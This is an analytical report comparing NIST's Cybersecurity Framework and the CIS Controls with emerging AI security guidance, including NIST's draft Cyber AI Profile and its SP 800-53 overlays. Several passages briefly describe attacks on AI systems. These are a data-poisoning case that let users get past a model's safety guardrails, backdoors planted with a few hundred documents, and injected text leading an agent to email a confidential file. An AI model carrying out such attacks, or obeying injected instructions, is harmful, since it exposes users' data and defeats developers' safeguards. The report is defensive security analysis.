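# Why AI systems lack an agreed security control framework like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the CIS Controls

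## What a security control framework is and how to tell whether AI has one

A security control framework is an organized set of controls, or of the security outcomes they should produce, that many organizations use as a common reference. A control is a specific measure that reduces a security risk and that someone can check is in place, such as a lock on the server room door or a weekly backup. With a shared framework, a company, its customers and its auditor can discuss the company's security using the same list.

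Most of the field starts from two such texts when securing ordinary computer systems. One is the Cybersecurity Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The other is the CIS Critical Security Controls, published by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit. There is plenty of security guidance for AI systems too, but as of December 2026 none of it is the starting point for most of the field. How much this matters depends on what the two established texts are for, and their purposes are rather different.

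### Outcomes, catalogues and ranked lists

The Cybersecurity Framework is a list of outcomes, meaning conditions an organization should bring about. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) groups them under six functions: Govern (set the strategy and decide who is accountable for it), Identify (know the assets and the risks), Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions are divided into 22 categories, which are divided into 106 subcategories. NIST says that the outcomes are "not a checklist", that their order doesn't indicate importance, and that each organization decides how to achieve them.

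An organization turns the Framework's list of outcomes into a plan by writing a profile, which selects and ranks those outcomes. The organization records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then works on the difference. A sector, or the users of a particular technology, can share a profile, which NIST calls a Community Profile. The Framework also has four Tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, which grade how rigorously an organization manages risk but don't specify which controls to use.

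The second kind of text is a control catalogue, a long list of controls to choose from. The main example is NIST's Special Publication 800-53. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, from the US government program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counts 1,014 active controls and control enhancements in 20 families. (An enhancement is an addition to a control, often a stricter version of it.) No one is expected to implement all of them, so a companion document, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sets out three baselines, each a minimum set of controls for a given kind of organization or system. An agency rates how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from unauthorized change) or availability (being there when needed). The agency then uses the baseline that matches the highest of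 the three ratings, so a system that rates low on availability but high on confidentiality gets the high baseline.

The agency then tailors that baseline by adding, dropping or adjusting controls, and records its reasons. A community that faces the same problem on many systems can do this once and publish the result as an overlay, which is a set of changes to an existing catalogue's controls for one kind of system. NIST's *Overlay Overview* presents overlays partly as a way to build consensus among people with a common interest, which makes them an obvious candidate for an agreed set of AI controls.

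The baselines document states the assumptions behind its three baselines, for instance that systems are networked and general-purpose. The baselines leave out some threats, including insiders and advanced persistent threats (patient, well-funded intruders who often work for a state). An organization that faces either will probably need more than the high baseline. That includes leading AI companies, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as facing nation-state threats beyond what any one company can handle.

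CIS takes a third approach, a ranked list. The 18 "Controls" in version 8.1 are headings, such as Data Protection or Malware Defenses. They contain 153 individual measures, which CIS calls "safeguards" and others call controls. CIS sorts the safeguards into three cumulative implementation groups according to an enterprise's risks and resources. The first group, IG1, is a baseline of 56 safeguards that every enterprise should have, and CIS describes it as an emerging minimum standard.

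### Who can read a file

The difference between these three texts is easiest to see by applying them to the same need. Suppose a company keeps its salary records in a file on a server and wants to control who can read it.

Two subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework apply most directly here. PR.AA-05 calls for an organization to define access permissions in a policy, and to manage, enforce and review them. The permissions should also reflect least privilege (people get only the access their work requires) and separation of duties (no one person controls every step of a sensitive task). PR.DS-01 reads, in full: "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected". An administrator could not configure a server from these two subcategories, and two honest auditors could disagree about whether the salary file passes.

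SP 800-53 is more technical. Control AC-3 requires the organization to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, lists files among the things to be protected. AC-2 requires the organization to specify who the authorized users are and what each account may do, and to update accounts when people leave or transfer. Some enhancements to AC-3 are much stricter. Under mandatory access control, for example, an employee who may read the salary file cannot pass its contents to someone who may not. Dual authorization requires two people to approve a sensitive action. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes the basic AC-3 control in all three of its baselines but includes none of these enhancements, so an organization that wants them has to choose them itself.

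CIS covers the need in one instruction, safeguard 3.3: "Configure data access control lists based on a user's need to know." The safeguard applies to local and remote file systems, databases and applications. CIS puts it in Implementation Group 1 (IG1), so even a small firm should do it. IG2 adds encrypting the stored file on the server. IG3 adds logging access to the file and reviewing everyone's access rights at least once a year.

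Unused accounts show the difference in detail even more clearly. A former contractor's forgotten login is a classic way for the wrong person to reach the salary file. The Cybersecurity Framework calls for permissions to be "reviewed". SP 800-53 has an enhancement for disabling inactive accounts, but leaves the organization to fill in the number of days. CIS requires disabling them after 45 days of inactivity, where the system supports it, and an auditor can check that by querying the login records. An auditor can also check the SP 800-53 enhancement once the company has chosen a number, though the wording doesn't prevent the company from choosing an unreasonable one. CIS still requires some judgment, since somebody has to decide who needs to know the salaries.

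### What changes when the system is an AI system

Everything above about the salaries also applies to model weights, which are stored as a file. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. NIST says explicitly that the Cybersecurity Framework covers AI systems. CIS has published three companion guides, on language models, on agents and on the protocol that connects models to tools, and presents them as extending its existing Controls "without introducing a new framework". A skeptic could conclude from this that AI already has a security control framework.

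The skeptic is about half right. Weights are one part of an AI system, and each part departs from ordinary software in its own way:

- Model weights: a reviewer can read a conventional program's instructions, but weights are learned numbers, and reading them does not readily show whether someone has altered what the model does.
- Training data: ordinary software merely processes data, whereas a model gets its behavior from data, so anyone who can slip text into the training set can change the product.
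- Training code and machines: these are the closest to ordinary software, except that tampering during a training run ends up in the finished weights, and repairing the code afterwards does not repair the model.
- The running model: programmers normally try to keep commands apart from data, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text, which opens the way to prompt injection, text in the input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.
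- Tools and memory: a conventional program carries out steps that someone fixed in advance, while an agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act) selects its own steps, and whatever it stores in memory can influence later ones.

The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and steps that turn raw data into a finished model. The three layers in the CIS guides instead describe a model in use.

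The old controls are least suited to data poisoning, which means planting data in a training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports a case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, the developer of the model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. The access controls that protect a salary file would not have stopped this, because the attacker needed no forbidden access to the developer's files. A check for unauthorized changes may have found nothing either, because the stored training data could have been exactly what the developer had collected. One outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework comes close. It calls for assessing the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquiring them, but it doesn't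 mention data.

An attacker also doesn't need much text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that a trigger switches on) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They add that the damage is hard to find afterwards because, while a security tool can flag a changed line of code, poisoned examples become part of the model's learned behavior.

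Agents create another problem for access control, because limiting who may read a file is no longer enough to protect it. AC-3 governs users and the processes that act on their behalf, which include agents. If an agent has legitimate access to the salary file and injected text causes it to email the file to a stranger, each authorization check may still pass. Other controls, such as those on information flow, might stop the email.

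In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems component by component and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws, and many are only partly patchable. They rated training data as the greatest overall risk. CIS can tell an enterprise to fix detected software vulnerabilities every month because a fix normally exists and someone can check that it is in place. When a weakness can be reduced but never removed, an AI control has to specify something else to check, such as a record of where the data came from or a limit on what the agent may do.

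### Six tests for an agreed framework

No standards body has defined "agreed framework," so the tests below are based on what NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the CIS Controls have together achieved.

1. One text that others refer to. When the writers of a contract or a sector guide need a statement of good security, they point to it and don't write their own. The usual instrument is a crosswalk, a table showing which items of one framework correspond to which items of another. NIST keeps such mappings from the Cybersecurity Framework to other texts, SP 800-53 included, and CIS realigned its own mappings to the Framework's version 2.0 when it issued version 8.1.

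2. An open drafting process. Outsiders can see drafts and object to them before the text is final. NIST puts changes to its baselines through public review with the stated aim of building consensus; how the original frameworks won agreement is a longer story.

3. Requirements specific enough to check. Two competent auditors who examine the same system should usually reach the same answer. CIS says that each of its safeguards defines measurement and needs minimal interpretation, which is true of the 45-day rule and a little generous to "need to know".

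4. An order of priority. A firm with one part-time administrator can tell what to do first. IG1 does this job for the CIS Controls.

5. An owner who revises it. Some named body has to keep the text current and publish what changed. The SP 800-53 catalogue that FedRAMP uses was last modified in May 2026. This matters more for AI than it did for file servers, since the systems change faster.

6. Recognition by buyers, auditors, insurers or regulators. Following the text has to count for something outside the organization. For US federal systems a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls is mandatory. The CIS Controls get softer recognition: according to CIS, several outside texts name them as a way to show a "reasonable" level of security.

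The Cybersecurity Framework would fail this list if it were applied strictly. It states outcomes, so it is weak on checkable requirements, and its priorities have to come from profiles that others write. SP 800-53 is more specific, but it leaves many blanks for organizations to fill in, and its order of priority is in a separate document. The CIS Controls do best on both checkable requirements and priorities, but they have no federal mandate like the one behind SP 800-53. Since no single conventional document meets the whole list, it would be unfair to expect one AI document to do so. The established documents meet it together, because a company can start from an outcome, follow a crosswalk to a control, fill in the blank or use the figure from CIS, and show an auditor the result.

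AI texts deserve the same allowance, but they must eventually lead to something an auditor can check about a training set or an agent. People who work in the field do not think they do yet. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, and their priorities include technical standards that would provide measurable security baselines. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. These priorities should be read with some caution because, as the paper discloses, several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) states more directly that the field lacks common tools for assessment and incident response. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for AI integrity that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete defensive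 guidance, and they want NIST to write voluntary ones.

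## How NIST and CIS reached agreement on their frameworks

NIST took one year to write the first Cybersecurity Framework, from February 2013 to February 2014. The group behind what became the CIS Controls started work in 2008 and released a draft in February 2009. Both groups worked quickly for documents that are now so widely accepted, largely because they chose and arranged security measures that other people had already written down and tried.

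### NIST's first year

The Cybersecurity Framework was a substitute for legislation. In 2011 and 2012, Congress considered bills on the security of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and banks whose failure would endanger the country, but enacted none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Obama then used his own authority to issue *Executive Order 13636* on February 12, 2013. The order gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary framework and one year to publish the final one.

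The order also required NIST to use voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices "to the fullest extent possible", favor no particular technology and hold an open public review. Homeland security and intelligence officials had to supply information about threats and vulnerabilities. The order gave no agency new power to regulate security, which probably made companies more willing to help.

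Two weeks later NIST published a request for information, a notice inviting anyone to answer a set of questions. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* reports over 270 responses, while NIST's *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013) covers 243. The difference may be spam and marketing material, which NIST did not review.

NIST's staff sorted the responses passage by passage and counted the themes. Of the 243 responses, 197 discussed managing risk as opposed to proving compliance, 183 discussed the need to understand threats, and only 51 discussed a baseline of core practices for every organization. Respondents used "security requirement", "security measure" and "security control" for the same thing, so NIST settled on "control".

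Many respondents already had standards they liked, including ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), SP 800-53 and the "SANS Top 20", then the popular name for the CIS Controls. Some warned NIST against writing new standards that would duplicate these. One respondent noted that control systems in sectors such as water last 15 to 30 years, so a uniform standard could force utilities into very expensive replacements. Another wanted the Framework to set desired outcomes, as the finished version does, and to point to standards that could help achieve them, without listing specific controls that everyone must apply.

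NIST then alternated drafts with workshops, so that from July onward participants always had a text to argue about:

- April 3, 2013, online from Washington: NIST introduced the project and announced the meetings to come.
- May 29–31, Pittsburgh: participants discussed topics from the responses in parallel sessions. NIST learned what was working, where people wanted more guidance and which topics to avoid.
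- July 10–12, San Diego: participants worked on an annotated outline that NIST had released on July 1. They discussed which categories to include and how to grade an organization's progress.
- September 11–13, Richardson, Texas: small groups went through a full draft dated August 28. Their feedback covered, among other things, how to express the Core (the Framework's list of functions, categories and subcategories) in terms of outcomes.
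- November 14–15, Raleigh: participants discussed the preliminary Framework, which NIST had opened for 45 days of formal comment on October 29, almost three weeks after the order's deadline.

NIST received 202 submissions containing nearly 2,500 separate comments during the comment period, and posted all of them "without change or redaction". It published Version 1.0 on February 12, 2014, exactly a year after the order. Over that year, NIST counted more than 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments.

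The comments changed the text, most visibly on privacy. The executive order required methods for protecting privacy and civil liberties, so NIST couldn't leave the subject out. The preliminary Framework covered it in a separate methodology, Appendix B. Many commenters objected that the appendix did not reflect consensus practice in the private sector and might discourage organizations from using the Framework. Many wanted privacy built into the Core, and several supported a different methodology that outside participants had proposed and discussed in Raleigh. In its *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), NIST concluded that Appendix B had too little support to keep and said it would put the alternative methodology into the section on how to use the Framework.

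### A permanent owner and two slower revisions

In January 2014, NIST planned to serve as the Framework's "convener" only until a nongovernment organization could take over. Congress instead gave it a continuing role through the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which became law on December 18, 2014. The act, as quoted in NIST's *Framework Development Archive*, directs NIST to support, "on an ongoing basis", a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards and practices for critical infrastructure.

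The Framework stopped being voluntary for federal agencies in 2017. A White House draft of a new executive order stated that each agency head "shall use" it. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the order, *Executive order addresses federal network and infrastructure cybersecurity issues*, agency heads had 90 days to report how they would implement the Framework. By then it had been in public use for three years, so the government was imposing a text that industry had already helped to write and test.

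NIST kept the same drafting method for both later versions, as shown by the counts in its *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018) and its public draft of version 2.0.

| Version | First step | Published | Time taken | Main public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Executive order, February 2013 | February 2014 | 12 months | 243 responses analyzed; five workshops; 202 submissions on the preliminary draft |
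| 1.1 | Request for information, December 2015 | April 2018 | 28 months | 105 responses; over 1,200 people at two workshops; over 120 comments on the first draft and over 85 on the second |
| 2.0 | Request for information, February 2022 | February 2024 | 24 months | 134 responses; 92 on a concept paper; 57 on a draft of the Core; online workshops with about 4,000 and over 2,000 people |

Both revisions took at least twice as long as the original, probably because the president had set a deadline for the first version. Version 1.1 took that long even though it remained fully compatible with version 1.0 and mainly expanded subjects such as supply chains and identity management.

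The falling number of written responses understates how many organizations took part. In remarks NIST published in 2016, its program manager, Matthew Barrett, said the 105 responses to the 2015 request represented thousands of organizations, because industry associations had written on behalf of their members. Participation also became more international, with the two online workshops for version 2.0 drawing people from 100 and 69 countries. At the start of that revision, NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Cybersecurity RFI* (2022) had promised public workshops and a chance to comment on at least one draft.

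### The short list that became the CIS Controls

The CIS Controls grew out of a complaint that there was already too much security guidance. In the mid-2000s, Tony Sager led a large group at the National Security Agency (NSA) that looked for weaknesses in technology and in working systems. In *What's in a Name?*, Sager recalls that his group kept finding the same problems in every domain. Good advice was plentiful, but most defenders felt overwhelmed by it, and the question he heard most often was "what do I do first?" He called a meeting to answer only that question, and it produced a two-page letter that went to some friends in the government.

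Accounts of how the project began differ slightly. In some retellings, the office of the Secretary of Defense formally asked the NSA for a ranked list, but Sager mentions no such request. Route Fifty's *Agreement reached on security controls for IT systems* (2009) dates the project to 2008 and connects it to data breaches at defense contractors, after which people wanted a standard of due care. In all these versions, defense officials wanted something much shorter than a catalogue.

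NIST already had a catalogue of security controls. John Gilligan, a former chief information officer of the Air force and the Energy Department, led the project that followed Sager's letter. In 2010 he told the U.S. House of Representatives that the federal security law of 2002 had called for minimum controls, but White House budget officials had told agencies to implement NIST's entire catalogue, then over 300 controls. He said no agency of any size could do that, and he called the result "scattershot".

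Paller (2010) was angrier in *Testimony of Alan Paller*. Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, described agencies spending their security budgets on binders of reports that were out of date by the time they arrived. He quoted a senator's figure of $38 million for three years of such reports at the State Department. He was hardly neutral, since SANS trained the technical staff he thought agencies should hire instead of report writers, but Gilligan and the senator made much the same complaint.

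The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, led the volunteer project that turned the letter into a full document. Many of the participants broke into networks professionally or responded to break-ins. They included the NSA's Red and Blue Teams, the US government's computer emergency team, the Defense Department's cybercrime center, and penetration testers and forensics experts from two companies, InGuardians and Mandiant. According to SANS's history of the project, which Security Current quotes, the group was surprised to agree that only 20 controls addressed the most common attacks.

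The project published those 20 controls in February 2009 as the Consensus Audit Guidelines and took public comments until March 23. Fifteen of the controls could be measured automatically. According to SANS, the draft went to several hundred organizations, and over 50 commented, mostly to endorse the list and refine the descriptions. InternetNews' *Experts Push Guidelines to Halt Data Breaches* reported at the time that one technical editor, the security expert Ed Skoudis, was responsible for reviewing the comments and recommending changes.

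### Known attacks decide what goes on the list

The group's working principle was "offense must inform defense". CSIS's *Twenty Important Controls for Effective Cyber Defense and FISMA Compliance* explains that defenses should be built on knowledge of attacks that have succeeded. In version 4.1 of the list, from March 2013, the SANS Institute's *Critical Controls for Effective Cyber Defense* states the principle as a rule for choosing controls: "Include only those controls that can be shown to stop known real-world attacks."

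In practice this meant every control had to come with an account of how attackers exploit its absence. For the first control, an inventory of devices, the account goes roughly as follows. A company connects a new machine to its network one evening and plans to install the security updates the next day. Attackers constantly scan for such machines and may break into this one overnight. A company that doesn't know what is on its network can't prevent this.

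The order of the list followed from similar reasoning. Using work by the NSA, the drafters gave priority to controls that did at least one of four things:

- they addressed conditions that attackers were actively exploiting;
- they worked against a large number of attacks;
- they blocked an attack early;
- they dealt with attacks that would do serious damage if they succeeded.

A SANS Institute poster for version 3.1 gives the NSA's ranking, in which a control was a priority only if it directly defended against attacks.

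The rule also gives the drafters a way to settle arguments. Anyone who wants to add a measure must name the attack it would stop, and the drafters can drop a control when attackers change their methods. In *New Threats Prompt Changes to Critical Security Controls*, Pescatore reports that the drafters of version 6 dropped one control and added protections for email and web browsers because of the phishing they saw in 2015.

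### Three homes and one steward

SANS managed the list at first. In 2013 it handed the list to the Council on CyberSecurity, an independent nonprofit, according to a SANS text that QualiWare reproduces. The Council became part of the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in 2015, as CIS's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity* records. After retiring from the NSA, Sager led a consortium formed in 2012 to keep the list current. He ran the project at the Council and continued at CIS.

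Volunteers still revise the Controls. CIS describes a consensus process in which practitioners from government, industry and academia pool what they know about current attacks and identify the controls that would stop them. The volunteers include people who find vulnerabilities, make security tools or run company networks. They also map the Controls to other frameworks and share tools and translations.

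Before each revision, CIS sets design principles that limit what the revisers may change. One principle for version 8.1 was consistency for existing users, so no safeguard moved from one implementation group to another. Earlier revisions made larger changes. Version 7.1 introduced the implementation groups, and version 8, in May 2021, organized the list by activity instead of by who manages a device, which reduced the number of headings from 20 to 18.

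CIS's history of the Controls gives release dates but not start dates, so its drafting times are hard to compare with NIST's. Version 8.1 of the Controls came out in June 2024, 37 months after version 8 and four months after version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework.

### Comparing the two routes

The two groups took about the same time to reach a public draft, but they differed much more in how they involved the public. NIST asked for views before writing anything, showed participants three successive drafts and posted every formal comment. The Consensus Audit Guidelines began with a closed group of specialists, and outsiders had about a month to comment on a nearly complete list. This approach can work for a small expert group when the list is short and most readers agree with it. A single editor worked through the comments, and that would have looked like a weak safeguard if they had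 been hostile.

Each process also left people out. NIST webcast its 2013 workshops but held them all in the United States, even though 157 of the 243 responses raised effects on global operations. Small companies had their own sessions only at the fifth workshop, after the preliminary Framework had been published, and few could have spared an employee for the three-day workshop in Pittsburgh. The participants that Route Fifty lists for the 2009 guidelines include no bank, power company or small business, although Paller expected banks to feel the effects "almost immediately". The guidelines also had no implementation group for small firms.

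Taxpayers paid for NIST's staff, while companies contributed their employees' time. The Controls also relied on donated time, with support from organizations that had something to sell. The SANS Institute's *Critical Security Controls* (2014), a poster, matches the controls with commercial products and marks the vendors that sponsored it or belonged to a SANS program. SANS says that its faculty and other members of its community reviewed the products. Even so, organizations can use a list of necessary defenses to decide what to buy, so vendors have a reason to want their kind of product on it. The known-attacks rule offers some protection against this influence, provided someone other than the vendor supplies the evidence.

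### What both groups could start from

Both groups could draw on a decade or more of earlier work. NIST had ISO 27001, SP 800-53 and mandatory standards for the electricity industry. The CIS Controls drew on the NSA's plans for securing networks and NIST's work on automated security checks, and by version 4.1 they linked each control to SP 800-53. People in the field had also reached agreements before. In 2000 a group of 42 settled on a list of the ten most serious internet threats, and in 2002 CIS, SANS and several federal agencies published a shared secure configuration for Windows 2000. An AI baseline can draw on earlier work in the same way for servers and user accounts, but there is much less to borrow for poisoned training data or for agents.

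Both frameworks could also draw on knowledge of real attacks, though the Controls made better use of it. Agencies and defense contractors each knew about the attacks they had suffered, and Dr. Dobb's Digest (2009) explained that the project combined that knowledge into one ranked list. Much of it presumably came from secret work, so outsiders had to take part of the ranking on trust. NIST had a right to threat information under the executive order, but its process mostly collected existing practices. AI companies have not yet built an equivalent list. Irregular complains that the field lacks common tools for incident response, which suggests that even comparing attacks across companies would be difficult.

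Participants in both efforts also trusted the convener. NIST is not a regulator, so a company could describe its weaknesses at a workshop without admitting them to its own regulator. Trust in the Controls effort depended more on individuals. Gilligan had run computer systems for two large government bodies, and Sager's group had seen more security failures than almost anyone. Trust in individuals is harder to pass on to a successor, which may be one reason the Controls eventually needed a permanent institution.

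Finally, using the frameworks was voluntary. Many commenters on NIST's preliminary draft wanted the text to repeat this throughout. People accept an imperfect text more easily if they can ignore the parts that don't suit them and try it in pieces. By March 2010, for example, the State Department was applying the Consensus Audit Guidelines to its servers and personal computers, but not yet to its routers and firewalls.

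The framework was voluntary, but companies were still under pressure to help write it. Congress had just tried to legislate when NIST began. The executive order also told regulators to review whether their existing requirements were sufficient, and told other officials to look into incentives and government purchasing rules. A company that skipped the workshops risked having others write the text that a regulator might later use. Without the prospect of regulation, it could be harder to get busy companies to take part in writing an AI framework.

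### Does consensus produce vague text?

Critics of consensus drafting argue that a text everyone can accept will require very little of anyone. NIST's process offers some evidence for this. NIST dropped Appendix B partly because it went beyond what companies already agreed on. Commenters disagreed about what it meant to "adopt" the Framework, and several wanted to leave that detail to supporting material. The executive order called for guidance on measuring performance, but NIST's first analysis of the responses listed metrics among the gaps. One respondent had warned at the outset that an overly flexible framework might not adequately protect all critical infrastructure.

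The same respondent also gave the main reply, that a rigid text could force some industries to adopt measures that don't apply to them or even do harm. NIST dealt with this by keeping the outcomes general and attaching references to more detailed standards. Organizations seem to use the texts together. CIS cites survey data showing that most users of the Cybersecurity Framework also use the CIS Controls, though CIS has a stake in that finding.

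The CIS Controls are also the best evidence that consensus can produce specific instructions. They could be specific because they asked a narrower question than NIST did, namely which defenses stop the most common attacks, and put it to people who could answer from experience. NIST asked what could work for every critical industry. The objection that consensus settles on a lowest common denominator is weaker against a baseline, because nearly every organization is supposed to be able to meet one. The objection becomes serious when an organization facing unusually capable attackers treats the baseline as enough, as a leading AI company might be tempted to do.

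A different objection applies even to a precise list. Bejtlich (2009), in *Consensus Audit Guidelines Are Still Controls*, called the guidelines a step in the right direction and thought that anyone without the 20 controls should implement them. But he wanted security assessed in the field, because implementing the controls would still "not tell you the score of the game". A company can have every control in place and still not know whether intruders are getting in.

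The guidelines partly did this, since one of the 20 controls was red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers try to break in. In his testimony, Paller also paired controls with tests of what actually happens. To check the device inventory, for example, an auditor would measure how long an agency took to notice an unauthorized machine. Paller compared four such tests with a federal audit from November 2009, in which the auditors had performed none of them.

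## The AI security frameworks available in late 2026

NIST and CIS are both extending their established frameworks to AI, each using much the same process as before. NIST is holding workshops and collecting comments in public, and its AI texts are still drafts. CIS worked with a small group of specialists and published its AI guides in April 2026. Standards bodies, volunteer groups and companies have issued many other texts, ranging from management standards that organizations can be certified against to lists of attacks.

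### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's main text on AI security is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a Community Profile of the Cybersecurity Framework released as a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. Two of its nine authors are from NIST, and the other seven are from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

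The drafting process resembles the one from 2013. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a public workshop in April and ran three working sessions in August and September. According to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025), more than 6,500 people in the project's "community of interest" contributed, though that figure probably includes many who only joined the mailing list. NIST took comments on the draft until January 30, 2026, and held a second workshop during that period. It received over 1,400 comments through the two combined. It held three more online sessions in April and May.

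No newer draft had appeared by early December 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". In August, NIST issued reports on the project's first workshop (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*) and its second (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Neither report revises the Profile. The existing draft is preliminary, and NIST had planned to release its first official one, the "initial public draft", in 2026. The project therefore has no official draft 22 months after its concept paper, whereas the first Cybersecurity Framework took 12 months in all.

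The Profile is for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI, or that wants to defend against attackers who use it. Megas and colleagues chose not to define AI, so that the text would stay useful as the technology changes. Their examples of AI include chatbots, agents, search engines, expert systems and a restaurant's software for forecasting demand. They assume the organization already has a cybersecurity program.

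The Profile contains no controls of its own. It takes the Framework's 106 subcategories and rates each one for three "Focus Areas":

- Secure: protecting the organization's AI systems, including their data and supply chains.
- Defend: using AI to improve the organization's cybersecurity.
- Thwart: resisting attackers who use AI.

That comes to 318 ratings, and someone who only wants to secure a model needs a third of them. NIST asked commenters whether it should present the three areas separately.

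A rating of 1 means high priority, 2 moderate and 3 "foundational". NIST warns that foundational doesn't mean low priority, and that organizations should consider every subcategory. A small firm may find this less helpful than the first CIS implementation group (IG1), which defines a minimum set of controls. The ratings also rest on weaker evidence than the early CIS list did. Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on field observations, expert opinion or both, whereas the drafters of the CIS list had to name a real attack that each control would stop.

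The draft lists "considerations" beside each rating, and some are much easier to check than others. For a high-priority outcome under Secure, that the organization understands the services it depends on, the draft calls for identifying which business outcomes rely on AI and telling the relevant teams. An auditor could ask to see that list. The draft also calls for users to understand how the AI makes decisions, which would be hard with a large language model, since even its developers can explain its answers only in part. Another entry calls for reevaluating the organization's tolerance for AI risk "on a frequent basis" but doesn't specify how often.

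Some entries read only "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that NIST found nothing specific to AI. These entries are useful because they show where a security team can leave its existing program alone. A future AI baseline could be much shorter if it did the same.

Parts of the draft are unfinished. The glossary is empty, several entries under Thwart still need references, and NIST left out its AI Risk Management Framework because it is being revised. The risk framework covers the responsible use of AI more broadly and refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework for security.

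NIST reports that participants at the January workshop asked for practical resources, especially for smaller organizations, along with use cases and more examples involving agents. They also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon go out of date. These requests are hard to combine, so NIST is keeping the Profile general and putting the detail in a separate set of control overlays. This division is sensible, but it leaves the Profile dependent on overlays that don't exist yet.

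Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the draft Profile as a de facto benchmark for "reasonable" security, even though it is not binding. A court would have trouble using the current draft that way, because a company shown to have ignored a high-priority outcome could reply that NIST invites each organization to set its own priorities.

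### The control overlays

NIST began writing overlays for AI after participants in the April 2025 workshop asked for more practical guidance, as NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains. The overlays would adjust controls from SP 800-53, and using them would be voluntary. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases:

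- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies;
- using a single agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for AI developers.

Only the predictive case has an annotated outline, which NIST circulated for the January 2026 workshop. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page, updated in October, lists nothing newer than the outline. NIST still plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

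After predictive AI, NIST plans to cover generative AI, then developers, then agents. This order is a little awkward because workshop participants kept asking about agents, and companies that train models have to wait for the third overlay. For developers, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes to connect SP 800-53 to two other NIST texts, one on secure software practices for generative AI and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST has so far described the developer overlay in only a paragraph, but it could become the closest thing to a baseline for training pipelines.

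The outline for predictive AI is detailed enough to judge NIST's method. NIST starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53, and then tailors the controls to two example systems, one that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants' resumes. This method ties each control to an attack, as the early CIS list did. But a taxonomy can include attacks that only researchers have carried out, so it doesn't show which attacks are common.

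The outline works through 11 sample controls and names 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate SP 800-53 baseline, which NIST assumes the organization has in place. The other six are enhancements that a typical agency would not have chosen, such as preventing data from leaving the system.

NIST tailored the controls lightly. It added discussion to all 11 but changed none of their requirements, and it filled in a blank for only one, the control on vulnerability scanning. SP 800-53 leaves the frequency of scanning to the organization. The outline calls for a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". An auditor can check the first two, but the last still leaves the frequency to the organization.

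The added discussion can still be valuable. NIST now applies least privilege to machines and AI agents as well as people. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the agents that monitor it, each with access only to the datasets and computers it needs. That way, someone who steals the monitoring agent's password can't use it to rewrite the training data. But NIST only asks organizations to "consider" this, so a company could decide against it and still comply.

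NIST's choice to assume the moderate baseline also limits who can use the overlays. That baseline has nearly 300 controls and enhancements, far more than a small company would normally implement. A leading AI company would have to strengthen the overlays considerably, since even NIST's high baseline isn't meant for the attackers such a company faces. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and may still change it.

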